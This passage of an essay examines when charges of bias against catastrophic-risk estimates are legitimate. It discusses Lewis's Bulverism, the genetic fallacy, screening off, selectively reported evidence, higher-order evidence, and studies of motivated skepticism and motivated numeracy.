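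But this part of the argument is itself about the psychology of people who make bias charges, and an outsider's motives don't make his charge false. By Yudkowsky's own rule, someone who wants to dismiss the charge should first show what is wrong with it. The temptation does support the weaker conclusion that the mere existence of a bias charge is poor evidence that an estimate is wrong. The charge takes so little knowledge to make that people will make it against sound estimates almost as often as against bad ones.

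### Bulverism and the genetic fallacy

C. S. Lewis had attacked the same habit among followers of Freud and Marx in "Bulverism", an essay collected in *God in the Dock*. The reference site Lewisiana dates the essay to 1941. In his examples, if a hundred men thought Elizabeth I a great queen, a Freudian would say they all had a mother-complex. If they thought freedom a good thing, a Marxist would say they were all members of the bourgeoisie, who profited from it.

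Lewis imagines that he has done his accounts and believes he has a large bank balance. Someone who suspects wishful thinking has to check the arithmetic, because examining Lewis's state of mind can't confirm the suspicion. If the arithmetic is right, discussing his psychology is a waste of time. If it is wrong, psychology may help explain why Lewis was so bad at it, but only after somebody has found the error. Lewis concludes that you must "show that a man is wrong before you start explaining why".

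He named the opposite practice after an imaginary founder, Ezekiel Bulver. At the age of five, Bulver heard his father say that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother answered, "Oh you say that because you are a man." Bulver concluded that he would never need to refute anyone again, because he could assume that his opponent was wrong and explain how the error came about.

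Lewis asks two questions of anyone who argues like this. The first is whether all thoughts are tainted by their origins or only some. If all are, the critic's thoughts are tainted too. If only some are, the critic has to explain how he identifies them, and he can't do so from the thinker's wishes. Some of what people would like to believe must be true, since no universe could contradict everyone's wishes in every respect. The second question is whether the taint makes a thought untrue. If it doesn't, showing that a thought is tainted doesn't refute it.

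Lewis also calls Bulverism "a truly democratic game", because everyone can play it. His own example was religion. Critics say that comfortable parsons had a motive to promise the poor a reward in heaven, and believers can reply that modern people have a motive to deny eternal punishment. In a dispute about catastrophes, an optimist can say that researchers exaggerate the danger because it makes their work important, and a researcher can answer that the optimist can't bear to think about dying. Both may be right about the other's motives, but that wouldn't change the size of the danger.

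Logicians call this kind of mistake the genetic fallacy, which means judging whether a belief is true by where it came from. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, traces the term to the 1920s or 1930s, when it referred to confusing the history of a scientific theory with its logical structure. The usual example is the chemist August Kekulé, who first saw the ring structure of benzene in a dream. Experiments later confirmed the structure, so the dream is no objection to it. The philosopher Maarten Boudry describes a case in which the alarm was correct. German scientists in the Nazi period were among the first to show that smoking causes cancer, and Hitler gave money to an institute that studied the dangers of tobacco. When Western countries considered smoking bans much later, the tobacco industry pointed to this history, which had no bearing on whether smoking causes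 cancer.

Klement adds that an unreliable origin rarely shows that a belief is false. A toy that answers yes or no at random will be right about half the time. A critic can argue that a belief is false because of its origin only if the source is wrong more often than right, and such sources are rare. Klement gives the examples of teenagers determined to disagree with their parents about everything and astrologers who make very detailed predictions.

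The astrologer is the more useful comparison for forecasts of catastrophe. Her detailed predictions usually fail because most detailed predictions are false, whoever makes them. Likewise, if a toy that gives random answers said yes to "Will an asteroid destroy a city this year?", nobody should put the chance at a half. The answer carries no information, so the listener should rely on the frequency of such impacts, which is very low. A critic who shows that an alarm came from a worthless source may therefore be right to think the catastrophe improbable, but his reason is the low frequency, and he should be ready to defend that figure.

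Some philosophers, such as McBrayer (2018) in *The Epistemology of Genealogies*, deny that there is a genetic fallacy. McBrayer says that learning that a belief came from a process that is right 90% of the time is a good reason to accept it. He is arguing against the view that a belief's origins are never relevant. Lewis and Yudkowsky can agree with him, since they object to people who use a belief's origin in place of an argument.

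### What Yudkowsky adds to Lewis

Yudkowsky (2016), in *Bulverism*, a short entry for the website Arbital, used Lewis's term for explaining what goes wrong in people's minds before explaining why their belief is wrong. Arbital banned the practice. Writers could speculate about psychology only if they labelled it each time and had first made the case on the facts. For example, before explaining why people believe in UFOs, a writer could link to a page arguing that there are none. Yudkowsky acknowledged that the rule would make articles less fun to read and said that this was intended.

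The chapter's earlier caution already differs from Lewis's rule. Lewis was writing about hidden wishes and class interests, which a critic mostly has to guess at, whereas Yudkowsky had just spent a chapter teaching errors that psychologists have produced in experiments. He is asking critics to hold back even when the bias is real and well documented. He also wants them to demonstrate their competence. A critic who finds an error in a calculation about viruses has shown that he can follow the calculation, which gives his audience some reason to listen when he turns to the author's psychology.

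Most of Lewis's examples are also claims that are either true or false, whereas an estimate of catastrophic risk is a number. Proving that the estimate's author is biased doesn't supply a better estimate.

### Charges that lead back to the facts

Yudkowsky says that arguments from heuristics and biases are harder to abuse than psychoanalysis. His example is the conjunction fallacy. Someone who alleges it will naturally list the details they think make the story improbable, and other people can then argue about those details.

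Suppose a report predicts that a cult will steal a modified virus from a government laboratory, release it at an airport and kill a billion people. A critic accuses the author of the conjunction fallacy, citing the cult, the theft and the airport as doubtful details. The author may answer that an accidental leak could kill as many people. If she is right, those details make her story less likely than a pandemic of that size, but they don't limit the risk of the pandemic. The critic might do better to question the virology, such as whether the virus would spread before people felt ill or whether a vaccine would take more than a year. The author can't simply drop those claims, because a billion deaths may depend on both.

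An experiment by Johnson and colleagues, which Yudkowsky cites, shows why this type of error is easy to check. Business students due to travel to Bangkok said how much they would pay for insurance against terrorism. One group offered an average of $17.19 for cover on the flight home, another $13.90 for both flights, and a third $7.44 for the whole trip. Insurance for the whole trip includes everything in the other two policies, so it should be worth the most. Readers can see the error from the prices alone, without knowing what the students were thinking.

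A suspicion of the planning fallacy, the habit of expecting projects to finish too soon, can also be checked against facts. Buehler and colleagues asked psychology students when they would submit their theses. The students took 55 days on average, 22 days longer than they had expected and seven days longer than their worst-case forecasts. If a government promises that a defence against a new weapon will be ready in five years, a critic who suspects the planning fallacy can test the promise by looking up how long similar projects took, instead of just calling the government naive.

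The critic loses this advantage if he says "conjunction fallacy" and stops there, because he has then done no more than Bulver. Listing the details isn't enough to prove an error either, since the author may already have allowed for them. Yudkowsky warns that people should not let even this kind of charge turn the argument to psychology.

### When nobody can find an error

The weakest part of the case is Yudkowsky's suggestion that psychology doesn't matter if there are no factual errors. A reviewer who finds no errors may still have missed some. The physicists who planned the Castle Bravo nuclear test, for example, expected a yield of four to eight megatons and got fifteen, because they had overlooked a reaction in lithium-7.

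Suppose that 40% of risk reports contain a consequential error, and that a reviewer catches 70% of these errors. Out of 100 reports, 40 have an error and he misses 12 of them. He passes 72 reports, so one in six of these is wrong. Now suppose that he reviews 100 reports by authors known to start from their conclusions, and that 80 contain an error. He misses 24 and passes 44, so more than half of the reports he passes are wrong. The authors' psychology therefore still matters after he has checked the facts and found no error. It would hardly matter if he caught 99% of errors, because only about 0.7% of the reports he passed in the first group and 4% in the second would be wrong. Once someone has assessed an argument completely, its origin adds no information. Philosophers call this screening off.

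The rule is harder to apply to estimates with few checkable facts, and Yudkowsky gives an example. He once believed there was a 90% chance that someone would develop artificial intelligence between 2005 and 2025, with the peak in 2018. By the time he wrote the chapter, this seemed to him "complete gibberish". Nearly all of the period was still to come, so events hadn't refuted him, and he doesn't name any fact that he got wrong. He seems to have rejected the forecast because of how he had produced it. He says that he used to make up overly detailed scenarios without realising that each detail was a burden, and he asks where he even got the numbers.

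He could reply that asking where the numbers came from is a way of examining the argument. A forecast needs grounds, and a critic can reject one that has none without knowing anything about its author. This is a good reply, but it changes the rule, because the critic no longer has to find a factual error and can object that the estimate lacks support. That seems fairer to him, since otherwise anybody could invent an alarming number and demand that other people disprove it. Lewis's rule already allows for this, because declining to believe an unsupported number doesn't accuse its author of anything.

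Yudkowsky qualifies his position further in his 2008 essay *The Genetic Fallacy*, saying that evidence can be so clear that the source of an idea no longer matters, as with the structure of benzene. Without such evidence, he thinks people do need to consider the source, and should distrust those who have untrustworthy motives and can offer only their own authority. He compares this to trusting the chess computer Deep Blue. People who can't evaluate all the possible moves accept its advice because they understand how it searches for them.

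Many estimates of catastrophic risk lack clear-cut evidence. A doubter could redo Lewis's sum, but couldn't fully redo a virologist's 10% if part of it is her own sense of the danger. That sense is both a cause of her estimate and part of her evidence for it. In McBrayer's example of a similar situation, a driver believes his tank is full because the fuel gauge reads full, and then learns that somebody has cut the wire to the gauge. He has lost his reason for thinking the tank is full, but he has no new reason to think it is empty. He would have one if he had learned instead that the factory had installed the gauge backwards.

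If critics could show that virologists' sense of danger follows the headlines and has no connection with the actual danger, listeners should ignore the part of the virologist's estimate based on that sense and rely on whatever evidence remains. That alone wouldn't show that her 10% was too high.

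## When the origin of an argument still counts as evidence

A listener who could check every step behind the virologist's 10% would have no use for facts about her state of mind. Yudkowsky explains why in a 2007 post, *Argument Screens Off Authority*. In his example, a famous geologist called Barry and a delinquent fourteen-year-old called Charles each make a surprising claim about rocks. Their listener, Arthur, thinks Barry's claim is 90% likely to be true and Charles's only 10%. Both then give him full technical cases, which turn out to be equally good, with references that check out. Barry's fame now gives his claim at best a minor advantage, because Arthur had only been using it to guess how good Barry's reasons were.

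Write H for the claim, E for the argument once someone has fully assessed it, and O for the argument's origin. Then

P(H | E, O) = P(H | E)

The bar means "given". Once Arthur knows E, learning O doesn't change the probability of H, so E screens off O. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a sprinkler that makes a path slippery. The sprinkler runs for 10% of the night, and the path is slippery 90% of the time it runs. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery path at 9%. If they then learn that the sprinkler is running, they should raise it to 90%, and knowing that it is night makes no further difference.

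Expert opinion fits the same pattern. If a claim is true, there tends to be evidence for it, and the evidence persuades experts. Their belief is a sign that the evidence exists, so it tells little to someone who already has the evidence.

An expert may believe that a technology is dangerous because of the evidence or because of a bias. Yudkowsky uses two dice to show how such causes interact. We can't infer one die's roll from the other's alone, but if we know that one shows a six and that they add up to seven, the other must show a one. Now suppose that strong evidence of danger exists for one new technology in ten. A careful expert raises the alarm only when there is strong evidence, and a biased one raises it every time. Someone who hears the alarm but hasn't seen the evidence should be certain that strong evidence exists if he knows the expert is careful, but should put the probability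 at 10% if he knows she is biased. A charge of bias should therefore greatly affect his estimate, but not that of someone who has read the evidence and can judge it.

### What the equation requires

Arthur has to understand the argument, because otherwise he learns only that Barry can produce something that sounds good to him. If sound arguments would impress Arthur 90% of the time and unsound ones 60%, his being impressed favors soundness by a likelihood ratio of only 1.5. Barry's reputation could easily be stronger evidence than that.

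The speaker also has to give his whole case, including any authorities he relied on. The economist Robin Hanson commented under the post that people rarely give their whole case to an audience able to follow it, and that the arguments they present are often a small fraction of what convinced them.

Yudkowsky accepts that nobody can completely do without authority. A lesser authority is more likely to miss counterevidence, and a listener can't make up for that gap by studying the evidence the authority did consider. Some steps in an argument also depend on intuitions that take thirty years to acquire. Yudkowsky would therefore give slightly more weight to a statement about probability from the physicist E. T. Jaynes than to the same statement from himself. But he also says that "algebra trumps authority", which is how he found a small mistake in one of Jaynes's books.

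Others can't check the virologist's sense of danger in that way, so her reliability still matters after she has explained herself as well as she can.

### Evidence that someone has selected

A listener may understand everything he hears and still not know what the speaker left out. Suppose that a coin is either fair or lands heads two times in three, and that the two possibilities are equally likely. Someone tosses it exactly three times and gets three heads. The probability of this is (2/3)³ = 8/27 for the biased coin and (1/2)³ = 1/8 for the fair one, so the likelihood ratio is

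(8/27) / (1/8) = 64/27 ≈ 2.4

and the probability that the coin is biased rises from 50% to about 70%.

Now suppose that an advocate wants people to think the coin is biased. He tosses it ten times in private and will show three heads whenever he has them. He can do this unless he gets two heads or fewer, which happens 5.5% of the time with the fair coin and 0.3% of the time with the biased one. The likelihood ratio is now

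0.997 / 0.945 ≈ 1.05

and the probability that the coin is biased rises only to about 51%. The listener has seen the same three heads, but either coin would almost certainly have supplied them. If the advocate had failed to produce them, that would have been much better evidence, favouring the fair coin by about 16 to 1.

Three heads can even count against the biased coin. If the advocate shows every head he has, and there are only three, the other seven tosses were tails. The fair coin gives that result 11.7% of the time and the biased coin 1.6%. The likelihood ratio is 0.14, so the probability that the coin is biased falls to about 12%.

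Yudkowsky uses a similar coin in another 2007 post, *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*. A speaker tosses it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth tosses were heads. Yudkowsky says the probability of a bias towards heads could be almost anything, depending on how the speaker chose which tosses to report. The listener has to estimate how likely this speaker was to make this report if the coin is biased and if it isn't.

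He also gives the example of a game show. A contestant picks door 1 of three, hoping to find $100,000, and the host opens door 2 to reveal an empty room. Her best choice now depends on the host's rule for opening doors, though she sees the same empty room in each case. If he always opens a door with nothing behind it, she should switch to door 3. If he opens door 2 whatever is behind it, the two remaining doors are equally good. If he opens a door only when she has already picked the door with the money, she should stay with door 1.

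Selection doesn't contradict the screening-off equation if E includes all ten tosses. If seven were heads, the full list favours the biased coin by a factor of about 2.2, whether the advocate or his opponent reads it out. A listener who suspects selection should therefore ask for the rest of the list. If a report on dangerous research describes three laboratory leaks, he can ask how many laboratories the author looked at, over how many years, and whether she would have mentioned those that had no leaks.

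Even when the rest of the list isn't available, a listener can learn from when the advocate stops. In a comment under his post, Yudkowsky says that a listener's probability should rise with each point in a one-sided speech, because each point shows that the speaker had more to say. It should drop sharply when the speaker says "Therefore", because he has evidently run out. The same happens in the coin example if the advocate reveals his heads one at a time. After the third head, the listener knows that there are at least three, and the probability is 51%. If the advocate then stops, the probability falls to 12%.

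A weak argument from someone with every reason to give a strong one can be evidence against his conclusion. *Filtered data for a belief can rationally push you away*, an entry on the essayist Gwern's website, applies this to the backfire effect, in which people who hear arguments against a belief come to hold it more strongly. This response can be rational, though psychologists had treated it as plainly irrational. Someone who assumes that his opponents have presented their best arguments, and finds them weaker than expected, has a reason to become more confident in his belief.

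An advocate's conclusion is weaker evidence than the facts he cites. In *The Bottom Line*, Yudkowsky imagines two sealed boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Their owners bid for the services of a clever arguer, who writes the winner's conclusion at the bottom of a page and then lists signs in its favour above it, such as a blue stamp, which is more common on boxes with diamonds. His conclusion is evidence only of which owner paid more. A curious inquirer would first list the signs on both boxes and then write down a probability, perhaps 85%, that depends on those signs. Similarly, a reader who finds out that a company chose the conclusion of a safety report before the report was written should give that conclusion no weight, but should still count any true facts in the report, allowing for how they were selected.

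Yudkowsky warns that people can dismiss any argument they dislike by claiming that its author selected the evidence. Somebody who is annoyed by a report has usually followed the dispute and knows his own side's best arguments, so he has no reason to assume that the author hid more evidence in his favour. He has to address the facts she presents. The warning is right but incomplete, because people who have followed a dispute may also have heard selected evidence from their own side. A reader has a much stronger objection if he can name what the author left out than if he only suspects an omission.

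### Evidence about the person judging

Even if the author left nothing out and the reader knows the subject, the reader may still judge the argument badly. David Christensen's *Higher-Order Evidence* (2010) describes a medical resident who diagnoses a patient and prescribes drugs, then hears from a nurse that he has been awake for 36 hours. His lack of sleep has no bearing on what is wrong with the patient, but he should be less confident in his diagnosis until he has checked it. Philosophers call this higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about how reliable someone's reasoning is.

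The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* gives the example of a pilot, Aisha, who works out from her gauges and maps that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. The readings strongly support this conclusion. Then she notices that she is flying high enough to be at risk of hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs reasoning even though people still feel clear-headed. She knows that pilots who do such calculations at this altitude get them right only half the time. It would be reckless to head out over the Pacific, which suggests that she should no longer be confident that she has enough fuel.

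She can't solve the problem by rechecking her calculation, even if it is correct, because a calculation spoiled by hypoxia would also look correct to her. Christensen's example is a drug that impairs logical reasoning in 80% of the people who take it. He imagines being told that all bulls are fierce and that Ferdinand is not a fierce bull, and concluding that Ferdinand is not a bull. The experimenters then tell him that they put the drug in his coffee. His answer follows with certainty from the premises, and he might be among the 20% who are immune. But he has watched videos of drugged people who were equally sure of absurd answers, so he can't argue that he must be immune because his answer is right. Christensen says he has to "bracket" his reasons, or set them at least partly aside, even though nothing is wrong with them.

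Ordinary evidence against a conclusion doesn't have this effect. A juror who is sure that Jocko committed a murder may learn that Jocko has an identical twin. He can reason as before, but with the new fact included, his reasoning no longer points to Jocko. If the juror learns instead that somebody drugged him this morning, the evidence against Jocko is as strong as it was, but he can't trust himself to weigh it.

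Cognitive biases can be higher-order evidence too. Christensen's *Disagreement, Drugs, etc* (2016) lists emotional ties and implicit biases alongside drugs and fatigue. His *Formulating Independence* gives the example of someone who draws a conclusion from statistics and then learns that she is bad at statistical thinking. A charge of bias could therefore give a risk researcher good reason to doubt her estimate, if the critic has evidence that people in her position reason badly about such questions.

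How higher-order evidence affects people depends on whose reasoning they rely on. If a friend on the ground has the same readings and plenty of oxygen, Aisha's altitude gives him no reason to doubt his own calculation. Similarly, a colleague who can redo all of the virologist's work doesn't need to worry that the laboratory leak frightened her, though he does need to ask whether it frightened him. A reader who has to take her word for part of the estimate should worry about her fear as well as his own.

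### Whether good reasoning keeps its force

Some philosophers think Aisha should stay confident that she has enough fuel. Her altitude doesn't affect how much is in the tank, and the readings support the same conclusion as before. Declan Smithies argues that an ideally rational person would always know what her evidence supports, so nothing could mislead her about it. Others, including Maria Lasonen-Aarnio, think Aisha should believe both that she has enough fuel and that her evidence may well not support this.

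Lasonen-Aarnio considers a rule of reasoning that people should believe what their evidence guarantees. If Aisha's readings logically guarantee that she has enough fuel, then under this rule she should believe it. Someone could add an exception for people short of oxygen, but Aisha might come to doubt her grasp of the amended rule too, which would call for another exception. If the exceptions stop at some rule that applies regardless of doubt, Lasonen-Aarnio sees no reason why the original rule couldn't have applied regardless of doubt as well.

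In *Do Judgments Screen Evidence?*, Weatherson (2009) attacks a different part of Christensen's position. Weatherson argues that Christensen has to say that once a person has reached a judgement, only the judgement counts and her evidence adds nothing, just as fingerprints add nothing once detectives know that a suspect was at the scene of a crime. If the judgement then turned out to come from an unreliable source, the person would have nothing left to support her belief. Weatherson thinks this is false, because she would still have the evidence and could use it to defend her belief.

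Thomas Kelly raises a related objection. If people must ignore their original evidence when they learn they may be unreliable, someone could badly botch a calculation, modestly lower his confidence, and be as rational as someone who did it properly. Christensen replies that we can still tell the two apart, since only one got every step right.

The alternatives also have problems. A pilot who stayed fully confident and set off with a plane full of passengers would be very irresponsible. The philosopher Sophie Horowitz points out a problem with staying confident while also admitting that her reasoning may be bad. The pilot could do twenty such calculations, trust every answer, count all twenty as correct and conclude that the altitude never affected her.

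Miriam Schoenfield suggests a way to make sense of both sides. If someone who is always late needs to leave home at 10:30, the best plan for her to follow is to leave at 10:30, but the best plan to make is to leave at 10, since she will run late. Similarly, "believe what your evidence supports" would be an excellent plan for Aisha if she could carry it out, but if pilots at that altitude adopted it, half of them would act on wrong answers. Choosing the best plan to make seems right for people who have to act on risk estimates, because advice to trust good reasoning helps only those whose reasoning was good, and pilots at that altitude can't tell whether theirs was.

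Kelly and his allies are right that Aisha's readings never lost their value. She can radio them to someone on the ground, and if he gets the same answer, she can be confident again. A researcher who learns that she may be biased should likewise have someone else check her work instead of abandoning it.

### Causes that are also reasons

Philosophers have also asked when learning the cause of a belief should undermine it. In *You just believe that because*, White (2010) starts with his belief that his friend Tom has a baby boy. He believes this because he remembers that the baby is named Owen, which is usually a boy's name. The memory is both the cause of his belief and his reason for it, so it would be silly to object that he believes it only because he remembers the name.

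Weatherson discusses an earlier paper in which White imagined a pill that is equally likely to give someone a true belief or a false one. A person who learns that her belief came from the pill has no reason to keep it. White thought she was no worse off than someone who had studied evidence from which rational people could draw opposite conclusions. Weatherson disagrees, because the person who studied the evidence can explain her belief and knows what would make her give it up.

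News of the laboratory leak could have affected the virologist's estimate in three ways. She may have learned from it that a common type of air filter fails more often than she had thought, in which case it is a reason for her estimate, as the baby's name is for White's belief. It may have frightened her into giving a higher figure without teaching her anything, which would be closer to the pill. Or it may merely have prompted her to look through old accident records, as a dream gave Kekulé the idea of the benzene ring. A critic who says that she "just believes that because of the leak" hasn't shown which of these happened.

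Many beliefs also depend on accidents of biography. Someone brought up in a different community might have had a different religion, and the virologist might have thought pandemics less likely if she had trained as an economist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Christensen and Katia Vavova distinguish two rules for such cases. Under the first, people should revise a belief whenever they lack a good independent reason to trust themselves. Under the second, they should revise it only when they have a good independent reason to think they are mistaken. They argue that the first rule leads to scepticism, while the second avoids it. Under the second rule, the virologist doesn't have to change her estimate merely because an economist would have given a different one. She would need evidence that virologists are worse than economists at judging how likely pandemics are.

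### From a discount to a number

An argument's origin can justify giving the argument less weight if it shows that the author left out evidence, or that an expert's uncheckable judgement doesn't vary with the actual danger. Evidence that the listener is in a poor state to judge can also justify this. But working out what the estimate should be takes other information.

The coin example shows why. The advocate's method reduced the likelihood ratio from 2.4 to 1.05, so a listener who began at 50% ended at 51%. A listener who began at 10% would have gone to 21% on the unselected tosses and to 10.5% on the selected ones. Both listeners can work out how far to move from knowing the advocate's method, but they need some other reason for their starting point.

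The same is true of Aisha. The philosopher Roger White has discussed a rule that someone's confidence in a conclusion should equal her expected reliability, which would put Aisha's confidence at 50%. But suppose that pilots who set out for Hawaii have enough fuel nine times out of ten, and that hypoxia makes their calculations right only half the time, whether or not they have enough. Her calculation is then no evidence either way, and she should go back to 90%, the rate from past flights, though that may still be too low to fly on.

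Philosophers disagree about the size of the discount even in cases they invented themselves. Christensen reports that when he describes the drug and the puzzle about Ferdinand, some people find it obvious that he should be no more than 20% confident in his answer, others would stay fully confident, and the rest fall in between.

A track record can also show how much to correct an estimate. Christensen mentions a forecaster who learns that her weather predictions have been systematically too optimistic. If it has rained on 40% of the days when she gave a 20% chance of rain, she has a reason to say 40% the next time she would have said 20%. She can make this correction because she has predicted the weather on many days and seen what happened.

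When there is no such record, a reader may still be able to find out what a selection concealed. Suppose the newspaper that printed only the highest of thirty virologists' estimates gave a figure of 10%. If the other estimates were between 8% and 10%, the selection hardly matters, but if most were below 1%, it matters a great deal. A reader who knows only that the newspaper picked the highest can't tell which is true. He would need the other twenty-nine estimates, and once he had them, he could ignore how the newspaper chose the one it printed.

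## How knowledge of biases can make reasoning worse

People who have learned when to discount a biased estimate can still go wrong by looking for bias only in estimates they dislike. Yudkowsky calls someone who does this a sophisticated arguer, who immediately finds a bias behind any claim that makes him uncomfortable.

Suppose a man believes that a new technology is safe. He reads ten reports by people who think it is dangerous and ten by people who think it is safe. Bias has ruined four reports in each group. He knows nothing about biases, so he trusts all twenty, and the two sides balance. Then he reads Yudkowsky's chapter. The alarming reports make him uncomfortable, so he checks them for bias and correctly rejects the four bad ones, but he sees no reason to check the reassuring reports. He now counts ten reports for safety and six against, and he is more confident than before that the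 technology is safe, although he made no mistake about any report he checked. If he had checked all twenty, he would have counted six on each side.

Worse, he may also find a bias in the six sound warnings, since almost any argument resembles some bias. After that, no warning can change his mind, because he will reject each new one in the same way.

People with disconfirmation bias, or motivated skepticism, search harder for flaws in arguments they dislike than in arguments they like. Yudkowsky thinks this bias is especially harmful because two people who have it can read the same evidence and end up disagreeing more. He writes that if he is selective about which arguments he inspects for flaws, every new rule of rationality "makes me that much stupider". He also expects skilled critics to change their minds more slowly than unskilled ones, since they know more flaws to look for.

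In a 2007 post, *Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People*, Eliezer Yudkowsky describes telling his mother that when experts say they are 99% confident, they are right only about 70% of the time. When he hastily added that she should also apply this to herself, she answered, "This is great! I'm going to use it all the time!"

His addition makes a large difference to an estimate. In the earlier example, a listener who started at 1% gave less weight to the virologist's 10% and ended at 2.8% instead of 5.5%. If he is as overconfident as she is, he should reduce the weight of his own opinion by the same proportion, which returns his estimate to 5.5%.

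Yudkowsky also recalls a man who learned about overconfidence and decided that he couldn't trust experts' forecasts. The man then made his own forecast using a complicated and doubtful extrapolation from history, as if the experiments on overconfidence applied only to experts. Yudkowsky warned him about sophisticated arguers. The next time Yudkowsky said something the man didn't like, the man accused him of being one, without pointing to any flaw. Yudkowsky calls this a Fully General Counterargument, because it works equally well against any claim, true or false.

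### Taber and Lodge's experiments

These stories show that people can misuse the research, but not how often they do. Yudkowsky's experimental evidence comes from the political scientists Charles Taber and Milton Lodge. He cites a 2000 version of the paper they later published as *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (Taber and Lodge, 2006).

Taber and Lodge ran two studies, with 126 and 136 students at Stony Brook University. Each student first chose eight arguments to read about either affirmative action or gun control, from a grid of 16 that hid the arguments but showed their sources, such as the National Rifle Association. The students then switched to the other issue and rated four arguments on each side from 0 to 100. They answered questions about their attitudes to the issue before and after each task. Taber and Lodge also tested the students' political knowledge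 with 17 questions and compared the top third with the bottom third. Throughout, they told the students to be even-handed and to expect to explain the controversy to other students.

Taber and Lodge made six predictions:

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| People rate their own side's arguments as stronger (prior attitude effect) | Students did this on both issues in both studies |
| People work harder to refute opposing arguments (disconfirmation bias) | Students listed more thoughts about opposing arguments, and nearly all were critical |
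| People seek out their own side's arguments (confirmation bias) | The most knowledgeable students took 70–75% of their choices from their own side |
| Reading both sides makes people more extreme (attitude polarisation) | This happened to the students who had shown the most bias, but not to those who had shown the least |
| Strong feelings increase these effects (attitude strength effect) | Mostly true, with mixed results for the choice of arguments |
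| Political knowledge increases these effects (sophistication effect) | Clear for affirmative action, weaker for gun control |

On average, students spent only a second or two longer on arguments against their views than on arguments for them, and this difference could have been due to chance. Students who knew more or felt more strongly spent 25–50% longer on the opposing arguments.

The sophistication effect matters most to Yudkowsky's argument, but it is less secure than his summary suggests. Taber and Lodge measured how much students' ratings depended on their prior attitudes, on a scale where 0 means not at all and 1 means that moving from total opposition to total support would shift the ratings from one extreme to the other. In the first study, the figure for affirmative action was 0.67 among the most knowledgeable third of students and indistinguishable from zero among the least knowledgeable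 third. But for gun control, it was 0.63 among the most knowledgeable and 0.69 among the least. In the second study, the figures for gun control were 0.48 and 0.10, but the difference was only marginally significant.

The findings on polarisation are also uneven. After rating arguments about affirmative action, the most knowledgeable students held views that were about 27% more extreme, but the views of the least knowledgeable also became about 20% more extreme. Earlier researchers who directly compared attitudes before and after often found no polarisation. Taber and Lodge think those researchers used arguments too dull to provoke a reaction and measured attitudes too crudely.

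Taber and Lodge also measured political knowledge, such as how Congress overrides a veto, rather than knowledge of biases. They didn't assign that knowledge at random, so the knowledgeable students may have differed in other ways. To test Yudkowsky's claim directly, a psychologist would have to teach a randomly chosen group about biases and see whether its members then responded less to unwelcome evidence. Taber and Lodge's results still make his claim plausible, because knowing more fallacies, like knowing more facts, gives people more material for objections.

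Taber and Lodge also give a defence of their students, which is that someone who has thought hard about gun control may reasonably trust his own conclusion more than a new argument from a lobby group. They say that on this view one could replace "bias" with "skepticism" everywhere in their article. They don't think this excuses people who avoid the other side's arguments or become more extreme after reading a balanced set. But they admit that experiments can't establish where reasonable scepticism ends, because no experiment can show when people should change their minds.

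### Numerical skill and prior beliefs

A later experiment seemed to show the same problem with mathematical ability. In *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) asked 1,111 American adults to interpret results from an imaginary trial of a skin cream. Suppose that 200 people who used the cream got better and 100 got worse, while 90 people who didn't use it got better and 10 got worse. These results suggest the cream doesn't work, because a third of the users got worse, compared with a tenth of the non-users. Someone could wrongly conclude that it works by noticing only that more users got better than got worse, or that more users than non-users got better. Kahan and colleagues chose their own numbers so that both shortcuts would give the wrong answer.

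Other participants saw the same numbers presented as the results of a ban on carrying concealed handguns. Highly numerate people, who are skilled with quantitative information and tend to use it carefully, did much better than others on the skin-cream problem. Answers to the handgun problem split along political lines, most widely among the most numerate.

Kahan and colleagues explain this by what people stand to lose. A voter's opinion about gun control has almost no effect on crime, so being wrong does him no harm, but he may lose his friends' trust if he disagrees with them. Anyone can accept the easy, incorrect reading of the numbers when it suits him, but a numerate person is better able to find the correct one when it doesn't. They expect people to reason this way only on the few questions that have become signs of group loyalty. They expect skill to help on questions that don't divide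 Americans, such as whether antibiotics cure bacterial infections. If they are right, whether expertise distorts people's views of a catastrophic risk may depend on whether that risk has become a partisan issue.

The numeracy result has not replicated well. Persson, Andersson and colleagues (2021), in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy*, couldn't reproduce it. Neither could Connor, Sullivan and colleagues, who tested 746 western Europeans on immigration policy. Kahan had criticised some of the failed replications, but *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* notes that Stagnaro and colleagues (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, took account of such concerns and still found no association in a large US probability sample. People do seem to read political data in their own side's favour, but there is now little support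 for the claim that numerate people do it more.

The pattern may not be motivated at all, because Democrats and Republicans differ in what they already believe about handguns as well as in what they would like to be true. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2022), in *Rethinking the link between cognitive sophistication and politically motivated reasoning*, statistically separated the effect of political identity from that of prior factual beliefs in three studies. Political identity affected how people judged evidence, but the researchers found no sign that this effect was stronger in more sophisticated thinkers. The effect of prior factual beliefs was fairly consistently stronger in those thinkers.

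A calculation shows how prior beliefs alone can make people treat the same study differently. Suppose that 80% of studies are sound and always get the right answer, while the other 20% are worthless and are equally likely to come out either way. A new study reports that handgun bans increase crime. Someone who was 90% sure that bans reduce crime would have expected such a report with a probability of

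0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18

Worthless studies account for 0.10 of this probability, so he should think it 56% likely that the study is worthless. Someone who was only 10% sure that bans reduce crime would have given the report a probability of 0.82, and should think it 12% likely that the study is worthless. The two can therefore disagree about the study's quality even if neither is engaging in wishful thinking.

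But the first person should also become less sure that bans reduce crime, dropping from 90% to 50%. If he rejects the study and stays at 90%, he has used his prior belief to discount the study without letting the study lower his confidence. Likewise, someone who thinks a catastrophe very unlikely can reasonably suspect a mistake in an alarming report, but until he finds one, the report should make him somewhat more worried.

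### The bias blind spot

People may look less for bias in their own side's arguments because they think they are less biased than others. Psychologists call this belief the bias blind spot, and Emily Pronin and colleagues first studied it in 2002. Later surveys found it among forensic experts, who saw bias as a problem in their profession but much less of one in their own work.

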